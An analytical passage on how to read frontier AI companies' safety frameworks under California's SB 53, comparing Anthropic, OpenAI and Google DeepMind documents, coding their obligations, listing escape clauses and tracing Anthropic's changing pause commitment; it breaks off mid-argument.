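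Anthropic separated its compliance document from its own policy before SB 53 took effect. On 19 December 2025 it became the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). When Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, it wrote that developers would be "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks or face monetary penalties". It then gave its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of what companies were already doing. A reader could reasonably have concluded that this policy was about to become enforceable.

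Anthropic put its legal commitments in the Frontier Compliance Framework and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go beyond the law or differ from it. In a footnote to the policy's current version, Anthropic explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Where a law such as SB 53 defines the term with specific thresholds, Anthropic addresses those requirements in separate compliance frameworks.

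As with OpenAI, Anthropic's binding compliance framework covers some risks that its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't. The framework addresses cyberattacks, the four types of weapon in SB 53, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. GovAI found that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy in February 2026, along with references to cyber operations, which had never been a full category. GovAI suggests that Anthropic may have concluded that these risks were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

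The Responsible Scaling Policy, however, gives the public more information. The policy's Risk Reports contain roughly what a company would put in its quarterly summaries for California, according to GovAI. The state keeps those summaries confidential, while Anthropic voluntarily publishes the Risk Reports with redactions.

The drawback of the separation became visible within weeks. In December, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies couldn't quietly abandon their safety commitments as competition intensified. In February, it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. SB 53 requires a company to publish its reasons for a material change to its compliance framework, but not for a change to a separate voluntary policy. Anthropic explained the change openly and at some length, though SB 53 didn't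 require it to.

### When one document brings in another

A voluntary text can gain legal force if a binding text adopts it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The adopted text then counts as if the drafter had copied all of it into the binding text.

Courts generally treat a contract as adopting another text only if it identifies that text clearly and its wording shows an intention to adopt the text, not merely mention it. A contract can also adopt a text for one purpose only. In *Guerini Stone Co. v. P. J. Carlin Construction Co.* (1916), the US Supreme Court held that a subcontract's reference to a building's drawings and specifications served to show what work the subcontractor had to do, and did not bring in the rest of the main contract. A safety framework isn't a contract, so a court applying SB 53 could use these rules only by analogy, but they are a sensible place to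 start.

OpenAI's governance framework clearly incorporates legal definitions in one place. It defines "systemic" risks as "both catastrophic risks under the TFAIA and systemic risks under the EU AI Act" (TFAIA is another abbreviation for SB 53). This matters because the framework's own example of severe harm mentions more than 50 fatalities but not injuries. SB 53 also counts serious injuries, so an incident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would still be within the framework.

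The references to the Preparedness Framework are weaker. OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". The Attorney General could argue that SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company approaches each subject, and that OpenAI's own wording implies the description is incomplete without the Preparedness Framework. But "describe" does not express a commitment, and in the same passage OpenAI explains how the documents differ and says that the Preparedness Framework sets out its "own approach". When it announced the governance framework, OpenAI also said that the new document applied "relevant parts" of the older approach to its legal obligations. The natural reading is that OpenAI carried over the parts it wanted to be binding and left out the rest.

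There is a stronger argument at the end of the section on who is responsible for managing risk, where OpenAI writes that more detail on how it governs deployment "can be found in Appendix B" of the Preparedness Framework. The reference is to a specific part of that document, and internal governance is one of the ten subjects that an SB 53 framework has to address. Because OpenAI's own section on internal governance is short, the Attorney General could plausibly say that OpenAI relied on the appendix to satisfy the Act and must therefore follow it. OpenAI could reply that it wrote "can be found" only to show readers where to look.

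Even if the Attorney General won that argument, at most OpenAI's procedures for making deployment decisions would become binding, because those are what the reference concerns. The safeguards for High and Critical models, the part of the Preparedness Framework that outsiders would most like to enforce, would not become binding through it.

It is also unclear which version of the appendix would count, because OpenAI gives no date or version number for it. In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing a new Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). If the reference is to the text as it stood in May, OpenAI might have to keep following a superseded appendix. If it is to the current text, a change to a voluntary policy could also be a material change to the compliance framework, and OpenAI would have to publish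 and justify that change. A sentence such as "OpenAI will follow Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, as amended from time to time, and it forms part of this framework" would avoid both problems.

The Attorney General could also argue that the Preparedness Framework is enforceable without being incorporated into the compliance document, because it arguably fits SB 53's definition of a framework whatever OpenAI calls it. But the Act requires only *a* framework, so a company that has designated one and covered the ten subjects can argue that it has complied. Even if the Preparedness Framework isn't binding, OpenAI could violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements by falsely announcing that it had followed that policy on a catastrophic risk.

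### Companies with a single document

Google DeepMind seems to have kept its compliance document and its own policy as one document. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a GovAI staff member, tentatively welcomes this and considers the separation at Anthropic and OpenAI unnecessary. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no sentence like the one OpenAI uses to designate its SB 53 framework, but it increasingly looks written with regulators in mind. The April 2026 version has a new section on governance and a five-step process that ends in a "risk acceptance determination", a term from the European code. It also attributes the framework to "Google", whereas earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind".

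A company that keeps a single framework avoids the problem of incorporating a second document. But unless the framework says it is the company's compliance document under SB 53, readers have to infer that. If SB 53 covers the company, the single framework is the natural candidate, because otherwise the company would have no compliance framework and would be violating the Act.

The same reasoning is the best starting point for Meta, xAI and Microsoft. METR's survey, which predates SB 53's entry into force, lists Meta's Frontier AI Framework, xAI's Risk Management Framework and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework as the companies' safety policies. The titles don't show whether each company now relies on that policy for SB 53 or has a separate compliance document. Readers should check the company's legal and trust pages for a later document before treating the older policy as binding.

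### How much of a compliance framework is the company's own

A compliance framework can contain a lot of text that the company took from the law. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a hypothetical developer that draws mainly on the European code and less on SB 53. It makes the borrowed text easier to see by marking which passages came from each source and which came from neither.

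OpenAI's definitions are often nearly identical to METR's. Both describe cyber offence as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", and both list the same stages in making and using a weapon, from design to distribution. They also share three exceptions to a six-monthly review: the model hasn't materially changed, a more capable one is due in less than a month, or the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or safer. Both were working from the code, so the overlap doesn't mean that OpenAI copied METR. OpenAI then added material from SB 53, including the crimes of "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" in its definition of loss of control.

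The two texts diverge where the company has a choice:

- METR's hypothetical developer gives independent evaluators access to its most capable models, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts".
- The template calls for lighter tests at set points, including each doubling of effective computing power. OpenAI "may from time to time" conduct such tests.
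- METR's example of a cyber tier is a model that solves, half the time, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. It also lists the security measures required at that tier. OpenAI describes its tiers in words and doesn't list measures for each.

METR warns that its template isn't a recommendation and that the code doesn't prescribe these tiers, so OpenAI hasn't fallen short of a legal standard by departing from them. The comparison is useful because it directs attention to the passages companies wrote themselves. Two companies that borrow the same legal definition will look equally careful on that page, and will differ in what they wrote on their own.

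### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that publishes two documents can make a looser promise in its compliance framework and keep the demanding one in its voluntary policy.

OpenAI's documents fit this account fairly well. The rule at the centre of the February dispute is in the Preparedness Framework and has no equivalent in the document that replaced it as the binding text. The timing is suggestive, but even if no one had accused OpenAI of anything, it would have wanted a document for the European code before August 2026, when the European Commission's power to fine providers was due to begin. Anthropic's case is weaker evidence still, because it separated its documents before SB 53 was in force and included risks that the Responsible Scaling Policy later dropped.

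Separation lets a company use a voluntary policy to try out ideas that it couldn't safely put in a binding one. Anthropic's policy includes recommendations for the whole industry that the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone, and its lawyers might well have deleted them from a document enforceable in court. OpenAI's treatment of Astra suggests that a voluntary policy can still influence important decisions. Regulators and employees also benefit from having the legal duties in one place.

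GovAI's analysis of the Responsible Scaling Policy gives another reason for caution about strict promises. Under the older versions, Anthropic had an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, because that finding could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A legal penalty would presumably strengthen that incentive. GovAI concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

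Google's experience suggests that a company doesn't need two documents to raise its standards. In its April 2026 update, published after SB 53 took effect, Google began tracking some risks earlier and set a higher level of security against misuse. But it can accept a lower level if it judges its security to be adequate, and outside experts take part "as needed". A company may thus be able to keep a single document by making its commitments flexible throughout, which would also mean promising less.

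OpenAI also lobbied California to strengthen SB 53 in the last days of the state's 2026 legislative session, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Avoiding liability is therefore probably not its only aim. A stricter statute would bind its competitors too, unlike a stricter promise in its own framework. Companies seem more willing to accept enforceable duties when their rivals have the same ones.

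The evidence partly supports the criticism. Enforcement does seem to discourage specific promises about safeguards, but it hasn't made the binding documents narrower in every respect, since they cover some risks and smaller disasters that the voluntary policies leave out. Separating the documents is a defensible response as long as readers know about it, and Anthropic has made this clearer than OpenAI has. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary in the policy's first sentence. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework predates its governance framework, so readers won't learn from it that a different document now contains OpenAI's legal commitments. OpenAI could easily correct this in the next version.

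## Reading each sentence for who must do what

Once a reader knows which document is binding, they can work out what its sentences commit the company to do. Most of a safety framework is explanation, and a duty can easily appear in the middle of it. Close reading takes a few minutes a sentence, so it is best to start with the passages on testing, safeguards and release.

### Six things to mark

For each sentence, the reader marks the actor, the verb, the object (what the actor must do or produce), the condition that triggers the duty, the standard the actor must meet, and the evidence an outsider could use to check compliance.

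Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, systems that reach High capability "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before deployment. "Must have" makes the safeguards mandatory once a system reaches High capability, but the sentence doesn't name who must provide them. Its grammatical subject is the systems, which can't owe a duty. The reader has to infer that OpenAI is responsible, then look elsewhere to learn that an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

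OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is an easy requirement to accept because OpenAI also decides what satisfies it. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this standard "doesn't really say anything", since it would be the right test for any dangerous capability at any level. OpenAI promises to publish information about its safeguards for models beyond the High threshold, but it may redact or summarize that information. An outsider could therefore confirm that safeguards exist but not that they are sufficient.

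Conditions need particular care because safety frameworks depend on them so heavily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "if-then commitments", in which a model's reaching a set capability threshold triggers a specific response. It helps to mark how the response ends as well as how it starts. When a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI's policy is to "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Specifying a safeguard is less than installing one. (Elsewhere in the document OpenAI does require sufficient safeguards during development, so someone who read only the table of thresholds would underestimate the promise.)

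OpenAI also decides whether a model has reached the threshold. The condition still has some value. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some work because it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, and OpenAI designated the model Critical a few weeks later. But if OpenAI had reached the opposite conclusion, nothing in the policy would have let an outsider overrule it.

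### What the verb commits the company to

The verb gives a first indication of how firm a sentence is. The examples below come from SB 53 and OpenAI's two frameworks.

| Wording | Usual meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Shall" or "must" | A duty | A large developer "shall" comply with its framework |
| "Will" | A promise about future conduct | OpenAI "will complete a Framework Assessment" at least once every 12 months |
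| Plain present tense | A description of practice, and possibly a promise to continue it | "We document a justification" |
| "Should" | A recommendation or expectation | A Safeguards Report "should include" an assessment of the remaining risk |
| "Aim to" or "strive to" | A promise of effort, with no promised result | The Safety Advisory Group "will strive" to recommend non-disruptive measures |
| "May" | Permission, or a mere possibility | OpenAI "may also conduct a retrospective" after an incident |

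*The Deontic Gap* (2026), a comparison of the language of obligation in human and AI-written text, similarly distinguishes "should", which recommends, from "have to", which conveys constraint. In a company's own policy, "shall" and "will" usually mean the same thing. OpenAI uses neither "shall" nor "must" in its Frontier Governance Framework, so a reader who searched only for those words would wrongly conclude that it contains no duties.

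The rest of a sentence can remove much of the obligation that "will" creates. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI "will work with third-parties" to evaluate models independently, but only if it deems that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". In the governance framework, OpenAI "will in any event determine whether to update" its reports on its most capable models every six months. This commits OpenAI to making a decision, which could be to leave the reports unchanged.

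Sentences with "should" often don't name who must act. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI doesn't say who should require it, and it doesn't promise to stop its own training runs until the documentation is ready. It calls full safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments about risk) an "aspirational north star" and says it is working on a framework to codify the practices. The post is useful evidence of what OpenAI considers good practice, and it could become a commitment later.

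Sentences in the plain present tense are the hardest to interpret. "OpenAI implements appropriate safety mitigations" could describe what the company was doing in May 2026 or set a rule for the future. In a voluntary policy, OpenAI could argue for whichever reading suited it. The distinction probably matters much less in a compliance framework, since SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach and then comply with the document. A present-tense description in OpenAI's governance framework may therefore bind the company more tightly than a "must" in its Preparedness Framework.

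A change of verb between versions is easy to miss if one reads only the latest text, but software that compares two files will find it in seconds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management, identifies several such changes. In February 2025 xAI committed to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but by August the wording was "we may notify". Google DeepMind first wrote that its safety case for a model "will be updated" through further testing and revised threat models, and later wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".

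### How definitions shrink a promise

A defined term can make a promise much narrower than it sounds. The simplest check is to replace the term with its definition and read the sentence again.

At the start of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy very capable models until it has built safeguards against "severe harm". OpenAI defines that term as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. A cyberattack that cost $20 billion and injured nobody would therefore fall outside the promise, although the loss would be twenty times the financial threshold in OpenAI's governance framework. OpenAI says that its other safety work addresses smaller harms and that it set a high bar to keep attention on the worst ones. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but a reader who takes "severe" in its everyday sense will expect the promise to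 cover much more than it does.

Other companies set different thresholds. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI's threshold for misuse is more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but only from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. Numbers like these narrow a commitment but also make it easier to test. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase. That wording might cover more cases, but nobody could show that a particular case was among them.

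Some definitions narrow a promise by adding requirements. OpenAI treats a capability as a Tracked Category, the kind that triggers safeguards, only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Net new" means that people couldn't have caused the harm in the same way with the tools available in about 2021. A risk that nobody yet knows how to measure therefore doesn't qualify, however serious it might be. OpenAI can instead put it in a research category, where it mostly commits to studying the risk.

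Definitions also determine which models a promise covers. In its governance framework, OpenAI writes that "models in scope of this Framework" undergo automated evaluations before deployment. The framework doesn't define that phrase, and its introduction limits the risk processes mainly to models that OpenAI "has deployed externally". The sensible reading is that the tests apply to models OpenAI is about to release. Taken literally, the introduction would exclude every unreleased model, so no model would ever need testing before release, and OpenAI can't have meant that.

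OpenAI's framework covers internal use only in some cases where a model might evade oversight, and this limit is harder to interpret away. If OpenAI's staff used a new model for six months before its release, the framework wouldn't clearly require OpenAI to assess during those months whether the model could help somebody build a biological weapon.

The Preparedness Framework has a wider scope, which includes significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they represent "a substantial increase in the capability frontier". In doubtful cases, though, OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision about whether the policy covers a model, so the scope may be narrower in practice than a reader would expect.

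### Coding section 2.5 of OpenAI's governance framework

Coding means assigning each sentence to a category under fixed rules, so that someone else can repeat the exercise. Section 2.5 of OpenAI's governance framework, "Safety mitigations", is a good test because it covers when the company will hold a model back, which is the question most readers care about. The table paraphrases the section's six sentences in order.

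| Sentence | Actor | Category | Condition and standard | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Implements mitigations for systemic risks | OpenAI | Duty, in the present tense | "Appropriate", given how it releases the model | That some mitigations exist |
| 2. Tailors them to the model and its deployment | OpenAI | Duty, in the present tense | "As appropriate", to reach "acceptable levels" | Very little |
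| 3. Does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high | None named | Conditional ban | Starts if risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels"; ends if further measures "sufficiently minimize risk" | That the model is out, but not how much risk remains |
| 4. Relies on monitoring, experts and other techniques to see whether it needs more measures | "We" | Description | None | Whatever OpenAI chooses to publish about them |
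| 5. May approve a model for further development, internal use and deployment | None named | Permission | Risk within "acceptable levels", with "appropriate safety margins" | Nothing, since it requires nothing |
| 6. Documents why the risks are acceptable and when that might change | "We" | Duty, in the present tense | Draws on expert advice "as available and appropriate" | Whether the document exists, for anyone who can demand to see it |

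On this count, four of the six sentences are operative. Three state a duty to act and one states a ban. The other two are a description and a permission. None of the six uses "shall", "must" or "will". "Appropriate" and "acceptable" each appear in four sentences, and only the fourth sentence contains neither.

The two sentences that don't name an actor are about whether OpenAI can deploy a model, so a reader can't tell from section 2.5 which person or committee makes that decision. In California, OpenAI OpCo LLC is still responsible for complying with the ban.

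The third sentence is the only conditional ban on deployment, and it matters more than the other five together. OpenAI judges whether the risk exceeds acceptable levels. Elsewhere in the framework, it says that it considers the scale and probability of harm and adds safety margins. It also says that it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out. OpenAI gives this cautious practice as an example of what it has done, but doesn't promise to repeat it.

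OpenAI also judges when the ban ends, but the test for ending it is worded differently. The ban starts when risk exceeds "acceptable" levels and ends when new measures "sufficiently minimize" it. Presumably the measures must return the risk to an acceptable level, but OpenAI doesn't say so.

The ban also covers only deployment. In the fifth sentence, OpenAI permits continued development and internal use when the risk is acceptable, which implies that it otherwise wouldn't. But no sentence in the section forbids either one when the risk is unacceptable, whereas the voluntary Preparedness Framework includes a halt on development at the Critical level.

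Of the four operative sentences, the sixth is the easiest to verify, because the only question is whether a written justification exists. A regulator could ask for the document, but OpenAI doesn't promise in this section to show it to anyone else. The public can check more elsewhere in the framework, where OpenAI commits to publishing the changes and reasons for any material update within 30 days, and to publishing details of its risk assessments in system cards or other reports when a model launches. OpenAI also commits to assessing the framework itself every year, but it doesn't promise to publish the assessment, so outsiders might not be able to tell whether it took place.

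The public can therefore verify only OpenAI's duties to publish, while the duty to hold back a dangerous model depends on OpenAI's own assessment of the danger. Publication still helps with enforcement, because if a system card reported alarming test results and OpenAI released the model anyway, the Attorney General could use those results to begin an investigation.

### Sorting a policy by what it demands

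*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) applied a more formal method to OpenAI's voluntary policy, drawn from affordance theory, the study of what an object makes possible for its users. For instance, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate prevents entry.

The researchers treated OpenAI's policy as an object that can demand, request, encourage, discourage, allow or refuse an action, and coded its passages by these categories. Demands and refusals are the strongest categories and apply only to things that nobody can work around. The researchers coded separately for three actors: OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a person he designates), the Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They also compared the policy's coverage with the MIT AI Risk Repository,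 which sorts AI risks into 24 categories.

They found that the policy demands evaluation in none of the 24 categories. It requests some evaluation in three, requests some research in another three, and only allows evaluation in the remaining 18. They also concluded that it encourages OpenAI to deploy models with "Medium" capability for severe harm and allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones.

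The last finding is the most useful. It rests largely on a passage stating that leadership "can also make decisions without the SAG's [Safety Advisory Group's] participation." This passage qualifies everything in the tables of thresholds and safeguards, and a reader who concentrated on those tables could easily miss it. The board can reverse a decision, but nothing in the policy guarantees that it will act, so Coggins and colleagues coded this as a request for oversight.

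The finding that OpenAI's policy requires nothing is weaker than it sounds. Part of the reasoning is that the policy is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but that is true of every written policy, so it is hard to see what wording could have earned the top category. The paper's list of coded passages also omits the sentence that systems with High capability "must have" safeguards. The method combines how firmly OpenAI worded a promise with whether anyone can enforce it, and readers will usually want to know the two separately.

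The law has also changed the second answer. The paper appeared before SB 53 took effect, and Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically examine how the policy interacts with regulation. For the first five months of 2026, the same policy PDF was probably the text California required OpenAI to follow.

They present the study as a proof of concept, and it covers one document and three groups of decision-makers. It doesn't compare OpenAI's policy with another company's, so it can't show whether OpenAI's is unusually weak. Its findings will also become outdated, because OpenAI was already rewriting the policy by August 2026.

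### Scoring twelve frameworks

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025 and since revised, covers more companies. It compares each framework with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The researchers gave each company 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, weighted the criteria by importance and averaged the results. A phrase such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will".

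Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The "peer ceiling" in the table is the score a company would get if it used the best-scoring text from any of the twelve companies on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
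| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The best governance text was much stronger than the best text in any other area, probably because companies can copy risk committees and audits from older industries. Most companies hadn't done so, and the median was only 20%. Companies did relatively well on rules about who decides whether to release a model. The best text on risk analysis scored lower than the best text in any other area, and no company defined the risk it would accept in terms of both severity and probability. Scores were also very low for finding previously unknown risks (none above 10%) and for measures against loss of control (a median of 6%). All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

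The percentages measure frameworks against a deliberately aspirational benchmark. Anthropic's 34% is therefore not a share of what the law requires or of what would be safe. The researchers scored whether a framework describes a process, so a company could score well with a threshold set far too high. They disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. The scores are for version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten, and predate the capability levels that Google DeepMind added in April 2026.

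The researchers also warn that the gap between documents and practice can distort the scores. A company with careful staff and a brief framework will score too low, while one that writes detailed promises and ignores them will score too high. They give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. They argue that only outside auditing could reliably tell the two kinds of company apart.

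### Where coding goes wrong

Two careful people can code the same sentence differently. In section 2.5, someone who read the present tense as description would find one operative sentence, the ban. A more generous reader, who also counted the reliance on monitoring and experts as a promise, would find five. The count of four depends on treating present-tense statements about specific acts as duties. That is defensible for a document that SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow, but much less so for a blog post.

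The coding by Coggins and colleagues has similar borderline cases. They coded OpenAI's policy as one that "encourages" the deployment of Medium-capability models because OpenAI dropped the labels "low" and "medium", which it said had played no operational part in its work. Another coder might reasonably have chosen "allows", which would have made the headline finding sound much milder. They don't report how often independent coders agreed. The SaferAI team had two further researchers review every score and published the reasoning behind all 780, so readers who disagree with a score can see which part of the reasoning they dispute. For a smaller exercise, it is enough to write down the coding rules first, have two people code separately and report where they differed.

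Counting sentences is also misleading because they differ in importance. "Four out of six are operative" makes section 2.5 sound fairly strict, but the count would be the same if the ban on deployment were replaced with a promise to update a web page. A company could also raise its count by splitting one duty into three sentences. Weighting sentences by importance helps, but someone has to choose the weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, partly because of Google DeepMind's discretionary wording. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Naming the two or three most important sentences and saying what is wrong with them is usually more informative than reporting a total.

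The most damaging mistake is to penalise candour. In an earlier version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised that its evaluations "will be audited by qualified, independent third-parties". According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI ignored that commitment. In 2025 it replaced the promise with a commitment to outside evaluation when it judges that a deployment warrants it, which the commentary calls "weaker but more honest". Any scheme that scores wording alone will rate the old version higher, and a company that cares about its score will learn to write promises it doesn't intend to keep.

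The SaferAI researchers still have a fair reason to mark down hedged language. If a framework is supposed to let outsiders hold a company to account, they need to know in advance what the company will do, and they can't learn that from "may". The researchers accept that flexible wording can suit a document meant mainly to help a company learn. The practical answer is to score the strength of the wording and how well the company has kept its word in separate columns. The old audit promise would then score high in the first column and zero in the second, so readers wouldn't mistake it for the better safeguard.

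## Finding the clauses that let a company out

A firm promise binds a company to very little if another sentence lets the company avoid it. These escape clauses are often many pages away from the promises they weaken, in sections on governance, publication or definitions. After marking the main promises, a reader should therefore search the rest of the document for them.

### Seven kinds of escape clause

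The table sorts escape clauses by how they work. All the examples come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026.

| How the clause works | Example | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment at will | The Roadmap of safety goals is "subject to change" | Advance notice, and consent from someone outside management |
| Company as sole judge | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate | An outside reviewer who can block the decision |
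| Dependence on competitors | One duty to delay applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a similar model | A minimum standard that applies whatever competitors do |
| Elastic standard | Outside parties evaluate models "as appropriate" | A named test, a number or a date |
| Report instead of comply | Anthropic will keep to the safeguards it describes "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations" | Approval from outside management before any deviation |
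| Redaction | Anthropic's reasons for redacting "include but are not limited to" four that it lists | A complete list of reasons, and an outsider who reads the full text |
| Expiry | A delay ends once "we no longer believe we have a significant lead" | An end date, or an event that outsiders can check |

Anthropic's policy contains all seven, but that doesn't make it worse than its competitors' policies. A company that promises nothing needs no escape clauses, and Anthropic's policy is long and detailed.

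A clause that lets a company report a deviation instead of complying resembles the "comply or explain" rule in British corporate governance, which lets a listed company depart from the code if it tells shareholders why. That rule works because shareholders can vote against directors whose explanations they don't accept, which most readers of Anthropic's Risk Reports can't do.

Anthropic has partly closed the loophole in its redaction clause. It must disclose each redaction and bring in an outside reviewer if a heavily redacted report covers its most capable models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that METR reviewed part of the August 2026 report unredacted and thought the public version understated how much AI research was speeding up. But Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from passing on some forecasts. A reviewer in that position can warn the public that something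 important is missing but can't say what it is.

### How Anthropic's pause commitment changed

Anthropic's best-known promise was to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. That is how GovAI describes the commitment in the first version of the policy.

| Version | Position on pausing | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
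| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause if safeguards aren't ready for the next level | |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Keeps "our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards | Interval between full assessments rises from three months to six; rules on tests and safeguards become less specific |
| 2.1 and 2.2, March and May 2025 | The same | Anthropic no longer has to define the next level's tests in advance; one security standard stops covering sophisticated insiders |
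| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay only in two scenarios that depend on competitors | Adds Risk Reports and the Roadmap |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Adds that Anthropic may also pause in other cases | Clarifies the threshold for automated research |
| 3.2 and 3.3, April and May 2026 | The same | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers; new threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
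| 3.4, July 2026 | The same | Revises the threshold for automated research; unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Version 3.4 appears to be current. In mid-November 2026, Zinner found nothing on Anthropic's policy page dated later than August.

In version 2.2, Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The closest general statement in version 3.4 is that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing". This commits Anthropic only to consider a pause, whereas version 2.2 prohibited training or deployment unless those measures were in place. Anthropic (2026) explained the April addition as a clarification that it "remain[s] free" to pause whenever it sees fit, which any company can do without saying so in a policy.

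Version 3.0 also separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For a model that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It recommends that developers meet a much harder standard by showing that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get around the safeguards reliably. Anthropic could carry out its whole plan and still fall short of its recommendation, although it would have to discuss the shortfall in a Risk Report.

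The Roadmap goals, which Anthropic says "are not hard commitments", can still be precise. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished in October, though Anthropic assessed its own work. The goal has a deadline and a measurable result, which much of the binding text in OpenAI's governance framework lacks.

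### The promises that depend on competitors

What remains of the pause commitment is in Appendix A, which has three promises:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of safety, and delay until it can.
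- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford to copy, it will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That is probably the most likely situation, and also the one in which a pause would hurt Anthropic the most.

Both promises also depend on the term "highly capable", which Anthropic ties to its threshold for automated research. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. In July Anthropic clarified that it would not count a case in which AI greatly sped up research but other factors kept the overall pace unchanged.

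Small changes to such a definition can decide whether a company has crossed a threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the August report's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of double. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

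Anthropic could have used the new definition to put off the decision for longer, but on 10 November it disclosed in an investor filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold, and because it has strong, close competitors, it would struggle to show that nobody else will soon have a similar model. Meeting the threshold therefore brings more security work, more reporting and outside review, but probably no duty to pause.

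### The collective-action argument

Anthropic justified the change in version 3.0 by describing a collective action problem, in which each party acting alone can't produce the result that all of them want. The argument has four premises:

1. The overall risk of an AI catastrophe depends on several developers, not one.
2. What matters to society is this overall risk, rather than the risk from one company's models.
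3. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. The careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public, and the world could end up less safe.
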